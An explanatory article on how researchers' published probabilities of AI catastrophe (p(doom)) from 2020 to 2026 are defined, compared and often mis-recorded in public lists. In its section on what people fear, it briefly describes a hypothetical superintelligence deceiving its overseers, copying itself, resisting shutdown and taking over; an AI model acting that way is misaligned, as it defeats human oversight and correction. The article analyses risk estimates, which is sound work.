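# How researchers' published probabilities of AI catastrophe changed, 2020 to 2026

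## What a personal probability of AI catastrophe is

A personal probability of AI catastrophe is one person's numerical estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe. People who work on AI call it p(doom), short for "probability of doom". "Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people use it to mean human extinction, while others, as the news site Axios notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Philosophers use a wider term, existential catastrophe, for extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow.

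Since 2020, many safety researchers, heads of AI companies and critics have publicly stated a personal probability of AI catastrophe, and some later gave a different one. The figures range from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

### A degree of belief

If a weather forecaster's probabilities are accurate, it should rain on about three in ten of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Checking this requires her record over many days, because a 30% chance is consistent with both rain and no rain on any single day.

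A forecaster's 30% probability of rain tomorrow is commonly taken to measure her confidence that it will rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes the classic definition by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which is based on bets. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. If the forecaster would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at £30, her probability of rain is 30%. More generally, a person's degree of belief in an event is p if p is their fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Strictly, these are units of utility, because people don't value every pound equally.) The same belief can be expressed as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 3 to 7.

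Philosophers call these subjective probabilities because they describe a person's state of information. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an entry on an online reference site, gives the example of someone who flips a coin and slaps it against their wrist. The coin has already landed, so "50% heads" can only describe that person's ignorance. A friend who glimpsed the coin might just as honestly say 95%. Two AI researchers can likewise give very different figures for the same event because they know different things or judge the same evidence differently.

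One person's probabilities must still be consistent with each other. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so nobody can sensibly give 20% to extinction and 10% to existential catastrophe over the same period. Somebody who did would buy a ticket paying £100 in the event of extinction for £20, and sell a ticket paying £100 in the event of existential catastrophe for £10. Anyone who took the other side of both trades would gain at least £10 whatever happened. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists' studies suggest that people commonly break the rules of probability, and "in spectacular ways"; AI researchers presumably do too.

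### An event that has never happened

The comparison with weather no longer applies here, because a rain forecast can be based on counts from thousands of past days and there is no such record for AI catastrophe.

One school of thought defines probability as frequency, so the probability of heads is the share of tosses that land heads. This works badly for events that happen only once. A coin tossed once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however biased it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "problem of the single case" and points out that many events, such as a particular presidential election, are unrepeatable in a strong sense. People still find it natural to give such events probabilities between 0 and 1. Human extinction is an especially poor fit for the frequency definition, because the count so far is zero and would be zero in any world where someone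 was still alive to count.

A forecaster could borrow a frequency from similar events, but must first choose which events count as similar. In the encyclopedia's example, a man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is compared with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. The choice matters much more with AI. No new technology has killed everyone, but species that met a much more capable competitor have often died out. The estimate will be near zero if the forecaster starts from technologies and high if they start from species, and no statistic can show which comparison is right.

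The betting definition is also hard to apply, because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity goes extinct. A track record doesn't help much either. If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, that doesn't refute a person who said 10% in 2026, because they gave that outcome a 90% chance. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning AI pioneer who has given a probability of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reports.

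Numbers are useful partly because words like "possible" and "serious" can cover very different probabilities, and partly because numbers can go into a calculation. In his October 2026 blog post *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, one thousandth of the world's population. Even a rough guess is enough for this kind of argument, as long as it isn't off by a factor of a thousand.

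### What people fear

Most of the worry concerns AI systems more capable than today's. Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. The central fear is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist every attempt to shut it down. The result could be an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity, whether or not people die. Many researchers also expect that AI will at some point do most of the work of improving AI, so that each generation of systems builds a better one, and faster. This process, called an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement, would leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists it as the "nightmare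 scenario".

Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the risk from present models is low but that he worries about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement", according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

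Even if AI stays under human control, people could also use it to design biological weapons or to attack power grids and other infrastructure on a scale that wasn't possible before. Only some people include this kind of misuse in their p(doom).

### Where the practice came from

The programmer Tim Tyler made the first known use of the term p(doom) on 25 May 2009, in a comment on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality and, increasingly, in AI. He was writing about the end of the world in general, and wondered why p(doom) had been "so consistently overestimated". He argued that the end of the world is probably the most repeated wrong prediction of all time, and suspected that attention-seeking was part of the reason. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. The term stayed in use on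 LessWrong and among AI researchers, and came to mean the probability of catastrophe from AI.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a more careful figure in *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks published in March 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, so AI made up more than half of it. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each.

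Others have reasoned much as Ord did in reaching his 1 in 10 estimate. He started from what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a one in two chance of AI agents that outperform humans in almost every task within the century. If essentially all of the risk lies in those futures, his estimate implies a one in five chance of catastrophe once such agents exist (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The one in five is a conditional probability, meaning that it assumes something else happens first. A reader who is certain that such AI will arrive this century, but otherwise agrees with Ord, would therefore put the risk at 20%.

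Ord did not want anyone to rely on the exact value. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his caveat that the estimates serve "to show the right order of magnitude", but adds the worry that people might still anchor on them too strongly. Ord also argued in the book that a sceptic who says 1 in 100 is closer to his view of 1 in 10 than it looks, because it doesn't take much evidence to move from one figure to the other. A probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99, and 1 in 10 is odds of 1 to 9, which are eleven times higher. A piece of evidence multiplies a person's odds by how many times likelier it is if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, so a single finding that was eleven times likelier if catastrophe is coming would move the sceptic from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

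In February 2024, four years after the book, Ord reviewed the developments since then in a talk called *The Precipice Revisited*. The leading systems had become language models, which learn from human writing and were not inherently agents, so the threat scenario he had relied on no longer applied directly. He welcomed governments' growing attention to AI but thought it was bad that the largest companies on Earth had started racing each other. He gave no new estimates. He said his old ones were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none had "moved that far". For AI, he thought the picture was mixed, with no clear direction.

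If Ord's 1 in 10 is rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale, it covers beliefs from about 3% to about 30%, so he could have doubled his private estimate without changing the published one. The comfort he took from language models is also less justified now. By September 2026, Axios was describing a year of "breathtaking leaps in autonomy".

Until 2023, mainly specialists paid attention to estimates like Ord's. In March of that year, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model whose abilities unsettled people who had been building such systems for decades. Ord recounts that in May, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, voiced deep concern about what they had created. Both then signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority"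 alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability, but in July Bengio put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. He too had combined several estimates to reach his figure, including a 50% chance of AI with human-level abilities within a decade.

The wider public took notice in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. Hubinger supported him and put the probability of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%.

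### Who gives figures, and how far apart they are

Current estimates vary widely. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he finds "ridiculously high". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and a long-standing critic of such fears, regards every figure as a wild guess but considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Even without LeCun, the odds range from 1 to 9 (10%) to 9,999 to 1 (99.99%), a factor of about 90,000. Gowers observes that in some social circles, a 30% chance that AI kills everyone within five years is "not an extreme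 position".

The people whose figures get quoted are not a random sample of the field. For comparison, in autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their median probability of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years was 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Newer surveys have mostly asked different people or different questions. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential security, who already worked on the problem or thought hard about it, gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping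 the development of the most advanced AI.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about what worries them most about AI. The team's Responsible AI UK article is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. That finding is compatible with the 2023 result. A researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already here.

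None of these surveys follows the same named person from one year to the next, and an average can rise simply because different, more worried people answered. A person's figure can also change because the question did. Someone who said 10% for extinction this century and now says 30% for an AI takeover, assuming that somebody builds superintelligence, may not have changed their mind about anything. When a belief does change, the cause could be a new AI system, an argument, an election or a respected colleague's opinion, and the person's own account of it may be incomplete.

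## What must match before two figures can be compared

Two researchers who give probabilities of 10% and 50% may agree about everything. Their figures can differ simply because they are answering different questions. A p(doom) depends on four settings as well as on what the speaker believes:

- The outcome is the event that the figure is about, such as extinction or an AI takeover.
- The horizon is the period that the figure covers, such as ten years or this century.
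- The condition is anything the speaker assumes first, for example that somebody builds superintelligence. A figure without a condition is unconditional.
- Speakers also differ in whether they count other people's opinions. An independent impression is what a person would believe from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered figure is their probability after giving weight to what others think.

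Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, insists that each forecast have an objective measure of the outcome and a deadline, as Harford explains in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026). Many p(doom) figures have neither. PauseAI, a campaign group, warns in its *List of p(doom) values* that people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon.

### One set of beliefs, four answers

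Ruth, an invented AI researcher, thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will build superintelligence within ten years. If that happens, she thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover and a further 20% chance of some other permanent disaster, such as a dictator using the superintelligence to stay in power forever. She thinks a takeover would have a 50% chance of ending in extinction.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose Ruth thinks that AI can't cause a catastrophe on this scale without superintelligence, and that any catastrophe would follow it soon enough to fall within the ten years. She counts every takeover as an existential catastrophe and expects humanity to survive the other disasters.

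| Question | Calculation | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is extinction from AI within ten years? | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 9% |
| How likely is an AI takeover within ten years? | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI within ten years? | 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.2) | 30% |
| How likely is that catastrophe if somebody builds superintelligence within ten years? | 0.3 + 0.2 | 50% |

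Any of these figures could appear in a newspaper as Ruth's p(doom). A probability of 9% means odds of about 1 to 10, and 50% means odds of 1 to 1, a tenfold difference. A journalist who heard the 9% in spring and the 50% in autumn might report that she had become far more frightened, although she hadn't changed her mind about anything.

A real change can also go unnoticed. Suppose a year later Ruth raises her probability of superintelligence within ten years from 60% to 90% because AI has progressed so fast. Alignment research has also gone well, so she lowers her probability of catastrophe given superintelligence from 50% to one third. Her unconditional probability of catastrophe is still 30% (0.9 × 1/3).

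### The outcome

Ruth's 9%, 18% and 30% differ only in the outcome they refer to. Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, but takeover and extinction only partly overlap. AI systems could take over and keep people alive, and people could in principle use AI to make a pathogen that kills everyone without a takeover.

Confusing these outcomes can hide what people disagree about. In the comments on *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a LessWrong essay by Isaac King (2024), one reader imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob. Both think that humanity will very probably lose control to AI, and neither is especially worried that AI will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of control as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, says 5%, and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks humanity will probably stay in control. They should be arguing about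 whether losing control is acceptable, because Bob expects it too and accepts it in exchange for the technology.

Identical figures can also be misleading, because they may refer to different outcomes. *Taboo P(doom)*, another LessWrong discussion, points out that one person might expect AI to take humans apart for their atoms while another with the same p(doom) expects a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. These outcomes would probably require different measures to prevent.

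Even the standard abbreviations vary in meaning. "X-risk" is usually short for existential risk, but Gowers says at the start that he uses it only for extinction caused by AI. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, avoided this ambiguity in 2023 by publishing separate probabilities for different outcomes.

Interviewers sometimes ask about an unusual outcome. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes a 2023 interview with Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The interviewer asked for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100", and she said, off the top of her head, about 20%. Her answer isn't a probability of human extinction, because she could die in an AI-designed pandemic that most people survive, or die of old age before an extinction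 in the 2090s.

Speakers also have different routes to disaster in mind. The economist Noah Smith gave a greatly changed figure on Liron Shapira's interview show, Doom Debates. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot...*, Smith explains that he had previously been thinking mainly of long-term superintelligence, which he still considers unlikely to kill people. His figure therefore changed partly because he was considering different risks.

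### The horizon

A longer horizon can only raise a probability, because it gives the catastrophe more time to happen. If the risk is the same every year, there is a simple way to convert between horizons. Call the yearly risk r. The chance of getting through one year without a catastrophe is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − r)^T. The probability P of a catastrophe at some point in those T years is therefore 1 − (1 − r)^T. Solving for r gives:

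r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

Ruth's 30% over ten years is equivalent to a constant risk of 1 − 0.7^(1/10), or about 3.5%, a year. Dividing 30% by ten gives 3%, which is too low. A 3% yearly risk comes to only 26% over ten years, because each year's risk applies only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened.

The time horizon greatly affects how some well-known figures compare. Toby Ord's 10% was for the next hundred years, and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" was for the next ten. At a constant rate, Ord's figure comes to about 0.1% a year and Hubinger's to at least 1%. Ord's figure also includes existential catastrophes that people survive, so the gap between their estimates of extinction risk is even larger.

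A careless retelling can change a forecast's time horizon. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade", but a few lines later describes the forecast as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over a decade is about 4% over the four years to September 2030, while a 10% chance over those four years is about 23% over ten.

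A constant annual rate is a bad assumption if the danger clusters around a single event, such as the arrival of superintelligence. At 3.5% a year, Ruth's probability of existential catastrophe would reach 97% over a century. But suppose she thinks humanity will be safe once it gets through the period when superintelligence arrives. Even if she is certain that somebody will build it this century, and thinks a late arrival is as dangerous as an early one, her figure for the century is only 50%. A constant rate can also overstate the near-term risk. If she expects superintelligence no earlier than year six, her risk for the next five years is close to zero, but a rate of 3.5% a year gives 16%.

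Replies to King's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describe two people whose views don't fit the constant rate. One expects AI to seize a decisive advantage soon after it reaches AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as humans). For that person, nearly all the risk falls in the few years after AGI, so extending the horizon by twenty years hardly changes the figure. The other thinks today's language models will never become AGI, but that a real AGI would be hard to align. That person can give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

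Tetlock is involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. According to Harford, the systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. If the forecasts are close to those upper limits, the yearly risk nearly doubles after 2030, from about 0.12% to 0.23%.

Some figures have no deadline. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the AI company Stability AI, said 50% in 2024, "given an undefined time period". King notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the probability that AI ever kills everyone. A constant yearly risk can't produce such a figure, because any risk above zero adds up to near certainty over enough years. Mostaque's 50% makes sense only if he expects the danger to fade at some point.

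### The condition

A conditional figure leaves out the speaker's doubts about whether the condition will come true. A colleague might agree with Ruth that superintelligence would carry a 50% chance of catastrophe, but think there is only a 10% chance that anyone builds it within ten years. The colleague's unconditional figure would then be 5%, compared with Ruth's 30%, only because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

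A condition can also make the forecast period start at an event instead of a date. In 2011 an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. He chose to answer for the period "within a year of something like human level AI". That year could begin in 2027 or in 2060. Someone who comes to expect human-level AI thirty years sooner need not change such a figure, even though they now expect the danger much sooner.

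Yudkowsky and Soares object to single figures for a related reason. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they say they would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. Someone may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. If most people mean the second and everyone assumes they mean the first, the figures could discourage efforts that would have worked.

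Ruth could split her 30% according to whether an international treaty holds AI development back. Suppose she gives such a treaty a one in six chance, and thinks superintelligence within ten years is 10% likely with it and 70% likely without it. Her probability of existential catastrophe is then 5% with the treaty and 35% without it, and the weighted average is still 30%. Someone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty would learn much more from the two separate figures than from the 30%.

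People who work on preventing takeovers may need even more specific conditions. In the LessWrong discussion *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter describes constantly thinking about the risk if AI systems scheme against their developers, the risk if they don't, and the risk if a responsible company has a three-year lead.

### Other people's opinions

Ruth's 30% is her independent impression. Suppose an equally well-informed colleague says 10%, and she sees no reason to trust her own judgement more than his. There is no agreed method for combining the two figures. A simple average would make her all-things-considered figure 20%, while taking the square root of the product of the two odds and converting the result back to a probability would make it 18%.

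A researcher's independent impression can differ widely from their all-things-considered figure, which takes other people's views into account. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton put the first at more than 50% and the second at 10% to 20%.

An all-things-considered figure can change even if the person giving it has no new thoughts about AI. Suppose Ruth's own view is 30%, her colleague's is 10%, and she publishes the average, 20%. If he moves to 30%, her published figure rises to 30% although her own view hasn't changed. Readers may also count the same opinion twice. If Ruth and her colleague both publish the 20% average, an outsider may think that two experts independently reached the same conclusion, when each has deferred halfway to the other.

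### Bounds, ranges and non-answers

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, so it fits a belief of 11% or 90%. Treating it as 10% assumes the lowest value he could have meant. A bound can also hide a change, because someone whose estimate falls from 60% to 15% can honestly keep saying "more than 10%".

Ranges are harder to interpret, because people use them for different things. Legg was expressing doubt about his own number when he told his interviewer "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, assuming that very powerful AI arrives soon. That is the range of views he considers reasonable, and his own estimate could be anywhere inside it. When an interviewer offered 10%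 to 90% as his own guess, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, said it was "probably the range I would give too".

Recording Leike's range of 10% to 90% as its midpoint, 50%, would be wrong. The odds at the top of the range are 81 times the odds at the bottom. Someone with this range might pay up to £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if a catastrophe happens, and sell one for £90 or more, but refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone whose probability is exactly 50% would buy at any price below £50 and sell at any price above it.

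Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both described their probability of AI catastrophe as above zero. That could mean one in a billion or 99%. It rules out only the view that catastrophe is impossible, which neither man is known to have held.

### Scott Aaronson's 2% and his 5% to 50%

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a probability of 2% in March 2023 and a range of 5% to 50% in October 2026. The two estimates are for different outcomes, so the increase may not mean that he became much more worried.

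Aaronson's 2% comes from what he called his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote on his blog that it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers took this for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why his probability of catastrophe was only 2%. Aaronson replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never said it was 2%, and that his answer depended greatly on how the question was phrased.

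He then answered several questions separately. Even before AI, he had put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century, from nuclear war, climate change or anything else, at "way higher" than 2%. If such a catastrophe came, he expected AI to play some causal part, because AI would by then be part of everything people do. He compared this to the troubles of American democracy, where recommendation algorithms may have mattered without being the main cause. He said around 2% only for the narrowest question, whether the race to build generative AI would play "a central causal role" in human extinction. He gave a similar or even higher probability that the race would play a central role in saving humanity.

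He said his October 2026 range depended on the definition of doom. The range covered "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI playing a causal role. The comparable statement from 2023 is therefore "way higher" than 2%, which is consistent with almost any figure in the new range.

If the 5% at the bottom of his range is for extinction with AI as a central cause, his estimate rose from 2% to 5%, which raises the odds about two and a half times. That would be a like-for-like revision, meaning a new figure from the same person on the same outcome, horizon and condition. But it is a guess that the bottom of his range answers his old question. His statements are good evidence that his answer depends on the definition used, but only weak evidence that he became more worried.

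### Geoffrey Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist at Resolution, a nonprofit that researches alignment, and previously held the same post at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay in *Time* on 3 October 2026, he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In mid-October he gave 50% again on X, but this time on the condition that somebody creates superintelligence.

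Taken literally, these two figures can both be right only if superintelligence is certain. If Irving thought superintelligence was 80% likely and put the danger at 50% if it came, his unconditional figure would be 40%. But he seems close to certain that it will come eventually. In an interview recorded in June 2026, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (Reed, 2026), he expected it in roughly two to three years and allowed that it could take 10 to 20. His conditional and unconditional figures are therefore nearly the same if neither has a deadline.

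In his essay, he says he believes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though people might die later. Recording his estimate as 50% within ten years would therefore be wrong, and converting that into a constant 6.7% a year would be worse. He told Reed that he expects a "phase shift" when AI systems pass human level, and that all the existing evidence about their behaviour comes from before that point.

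Irving wants governments to slow AI development now, and the condition would matter more if they did. A lasting international pause would lower his unconditional figure by making superintelligence less likely, but his conditional figure would fall only if researchers used the extra time to make superintelligence safer.

Irving also writes that he isn't claiming precision. He chose a coin flip to convey that several fundamental debates about AI remain unresolved, so there is little point in contrasting his 50% with somebody else's 45%. Aaronson's range also reaches 50%, but it includes much looser definitions of doom than Irving's, which is everyone dying.

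### The case against giving a number

Given this confusion, some people would rather drop the term "p(doom)". King, who is worried about extinction from AI, called p(doom) "actively harmful" in a January 2024 essay. He labelled the essay complete speculation, informed by a lot of arguing on Twitter.

His first complaint is that P(doom) is ambiguous. It can refer to AI killing everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after somebody builds AGI or superintelligence, and he says there are about ten other meanings. Each leads to a different argument. Two people who only exchange numbers may never find out what they disagree about, which might be whether language models can become AGI, whether AGI would quickly turn into superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align.

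He also thinks the number persuades nobody. Most people find explicit probabilities strange, and extinction by AI is already a strange claim, so hearing them together makes it easy to reject both. In his experience, critics call the number made up and the conversation turns into a dispute about the nature of probability. He argues that campaigners against climate change and nuclear war made plenty of probability estimates but mostly kept them to academic settings. Finally, he says some people now use a high p(doom) to show that they belong to a group, which corrupts the discussion of the actual probability, and outsiders use the term to mock them.

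King's remedy is to tell people who understand probability exactly which events he means, and to use ordinary language with everyone else, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology."

That advice addresses his complaint about ambiguity without giving up numbers, since a speaker can state all four settings in one sentence. His complaint about persuasion is harder to judge, because his only evidence is his own experience of Twitter. One commenter replied that such debates are for the onlookers, who may quietly change their minds even if the opponent never does. Another thought that ordinary language would invite the answer that all technologies are risky and people are still alive, and couldn't see how to respond without probabilities. On his complaint that the number is a badge of membership, a commenter said that believing AI might kill everyone is a much stronger badge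 than any number.

The main defence of p(doom) is that a rough number is more informative than a vague word. A safety researcher who calls the risk "high" may mean 2% or 80%, and a listener who sees the researcher in good spirits will probably guess too low. "I'm worried about AI" also leaves out the outcome, time horizon and conditions. Critics reply that "worried" is obviously vague, while "40%" sounds exact, so people don't notice that they mean different things by it.

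A rough estimate can still be useful. One of King's commenters argued that p(doom)s could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so any figure might mean anything from 0% to 100%. Another replied that one should multiply the odds, not the probability. If the odds behind a 10% estimate are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the range is about 1% to 53%. That range is wide, but it excludes the views of many people in the debate. Shapira says that more than a third of his guests on Doom Debates don't accept that the probability is between 10% and 90%. He once hosted the physicist Max Tegmark, who said more than 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said less than 0.1%.

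Tegmark's and Ball's odds differ by a factor of at least 9,000. Ruth's answers differed by a factor of ten when she changed both the outcome and the condition. Different settings could easily explain a gap between 9% and 50%, but they are very unlikely to explain the gap between Tegmark and Ball.

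## How public lists of figures are compiled and where they go wrong

Most people see p(doom) figures in a compilation, a public list of many people's figures. Each row usually has a name, a number and a link to a source. The row often leaves out the outcome, time horizon and condition given in the source, and sometimes its number differs from the source's.

### From a remark to a row

In July 2023, Yoshua Bengio told Australia's ABC News, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." According to the article, that figure was based on a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI or people would turn the technology against humanity at scale.

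Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep the best-known compilation, a table in the article *P(doom)*. They listed Bengio's estimate as 50%. Their footnote quoted both of his inputs but left out his answer, so a reader who checked it would have found a 50% that seemed to support the table. The table still gave 50% in March 2026, but the editors have since changed it to 20%, citing the same 2023 article. Anyone who compares the two versions might think that Bengio became much less worried during 2026, but only the editors' reading of him changed. Other websites still host old copies of the Wikipedia article that give 50%.

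Even the corrected row changes "around, like, 20 per cent" to a plain 20%, with no time period and no explanation of what he would count as catastrophic.

Dates can also be wrong, partly because a web citation often gives both the day the source was published and the day an editor retrieved it. Wikipedia's table dates Shane Legg's estimate of 5% to 50% to 23 May 2025, which is when an editor retrieved the interview. Legg gave that answer in 2011. The row also describes him as Chief AGI Scientist of Google DeepMind, so a reader would naturally think a senior Google scientist had said this recently, when Legg said it three years before Google bought DeepMind.

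The same mistake seems to explain the date for Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. His 0% comes from a *New Yorker* article of 11 March 2024, but the table gives 19 June, which is again the retrieval date. For Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Grady Booch, a software engineer, the table gives 7 December 2023. Earlier versions of the table cite a *Fast Company* article from 12 July 2023 for both, so somebody probably swapped the day and month in 2023-07-12. Toby Ord's row has the date of an October 2023 news article, but he published the figure three and a half years earlier. Nine of the 39 rows have no date.

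An error of a few days or months rarely matters, but the date listed for Legg's figure is off by 14 years. Anyone who used the date column to plot opinion over time would put a remark from before modern language models among the figures for 2025.

### The main compilations

Wikipedia's table has one row per person, with links to sources, and the editors warn that the "exact outcomes in question differ from one prediction to another". When a figure changes, they normally replace the old one. Past versions of the article remain available, but readers have to know to look for them. Hendrycks's row is an exception, because a footnote to his "more than 80%" gives his figure from two years earlier, about 20%.

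PauseAI keeps its list as part of its case for halting AI development, and the page ends by inviting readers to join, "however high your p(doom) is". In later versions, each percentage links to its source. The list also gives one current value per person, though a few captions mention an older one. By May 2026 PauseAI had added other dangers among the names, including a gunshot wound to the chest, a year of weekly BASE jumping and one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette (a 1 in 6 chance of death, or about 17%). These comparisons make the percentages easier to grasp, but they add to the confusion about time horizons. The list gives shark attacks as a yearly risk, for example, while most of the AI figures have no stated period.

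The research group AI Impacts built a more careful table, *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, which has 25 estimates from 15 people and a link or reference for each. One column describes exactly what the person was estimating. Another marks whether the figure is their most recent, and old values stay in the table. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, is listed at 5% for 2021 and more than 10% for 2022. Both figures are for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from the same kind of AI, so a reader can see that he raised his estimate of the same risk. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, is listed at 7% for 2022 and 19% for 2023. Those figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for AI destroying the world and the second is for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control most thinking work.

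The page also has room for several conditional figures from one person. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave gave a 60% to 70% chance of significant harm from AI if nobody worked on safety, 30% to 40% with a moderate effort and 10% to 20% with the best effort. Someone compiling a table with one cell per person would have to choose one of these or combine them into a range of 10% to 70%, which would look like extreme uncertainty.

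AI Impacts also published the calculations behind some figures. The forecaster Peter Wildeford divided the possible futures up to 2100 into scenarios, and those that count as existential catastrophes from AI add up to about 25%. Human extinction accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of that, and a rogue AI taking sole control of the world accounts for 13. Another 7 points come from futures in which people use well-behaved AI but mistreat animals or digital minds on a huge scale. Few readers who see only "Wildeford: 25%" in a list would guess that the total includes these futures.

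AI Impacts calls its page an early draft that is "very incomplete and may contain errors". It adds that many of the estimators were guessing quickly or said that their probability varied from day to day. The source listed for Wildeford's latest figure, 22%, is "Slack channel & private conversation", which outsiders can't check.

Much of the page comes from a spreadsheet that Michael Aird created for Convergence Analysis, an existential risk research group. Readers suggested entries in comments, and Aird copied in the relevant ones. He warned that many of the estimators had probably seen each other's figures, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. A copy from May 2020 has a column headed "Have I properly read the source myself?", and Aird answered no for Martin Rees's even odds that civilisation survives the century.

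AI Impacts' page omits useful details from Aird's spreadsheet. Aird entered about 5% for Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and noted that this covered only AI working against humans and was Shah's opinion before he took account of other people's. Aird also thought that Shah had raised the figure to about 9% later in 2020. AI Impacts lists Shah at 5% for "AI-induced existential risk" and marks this as his most recent figure. A reader of that page would compare Shah's independent estimate for one type of AI risk with other people's estimates of the total, and would miss the revision Aird had recorded.

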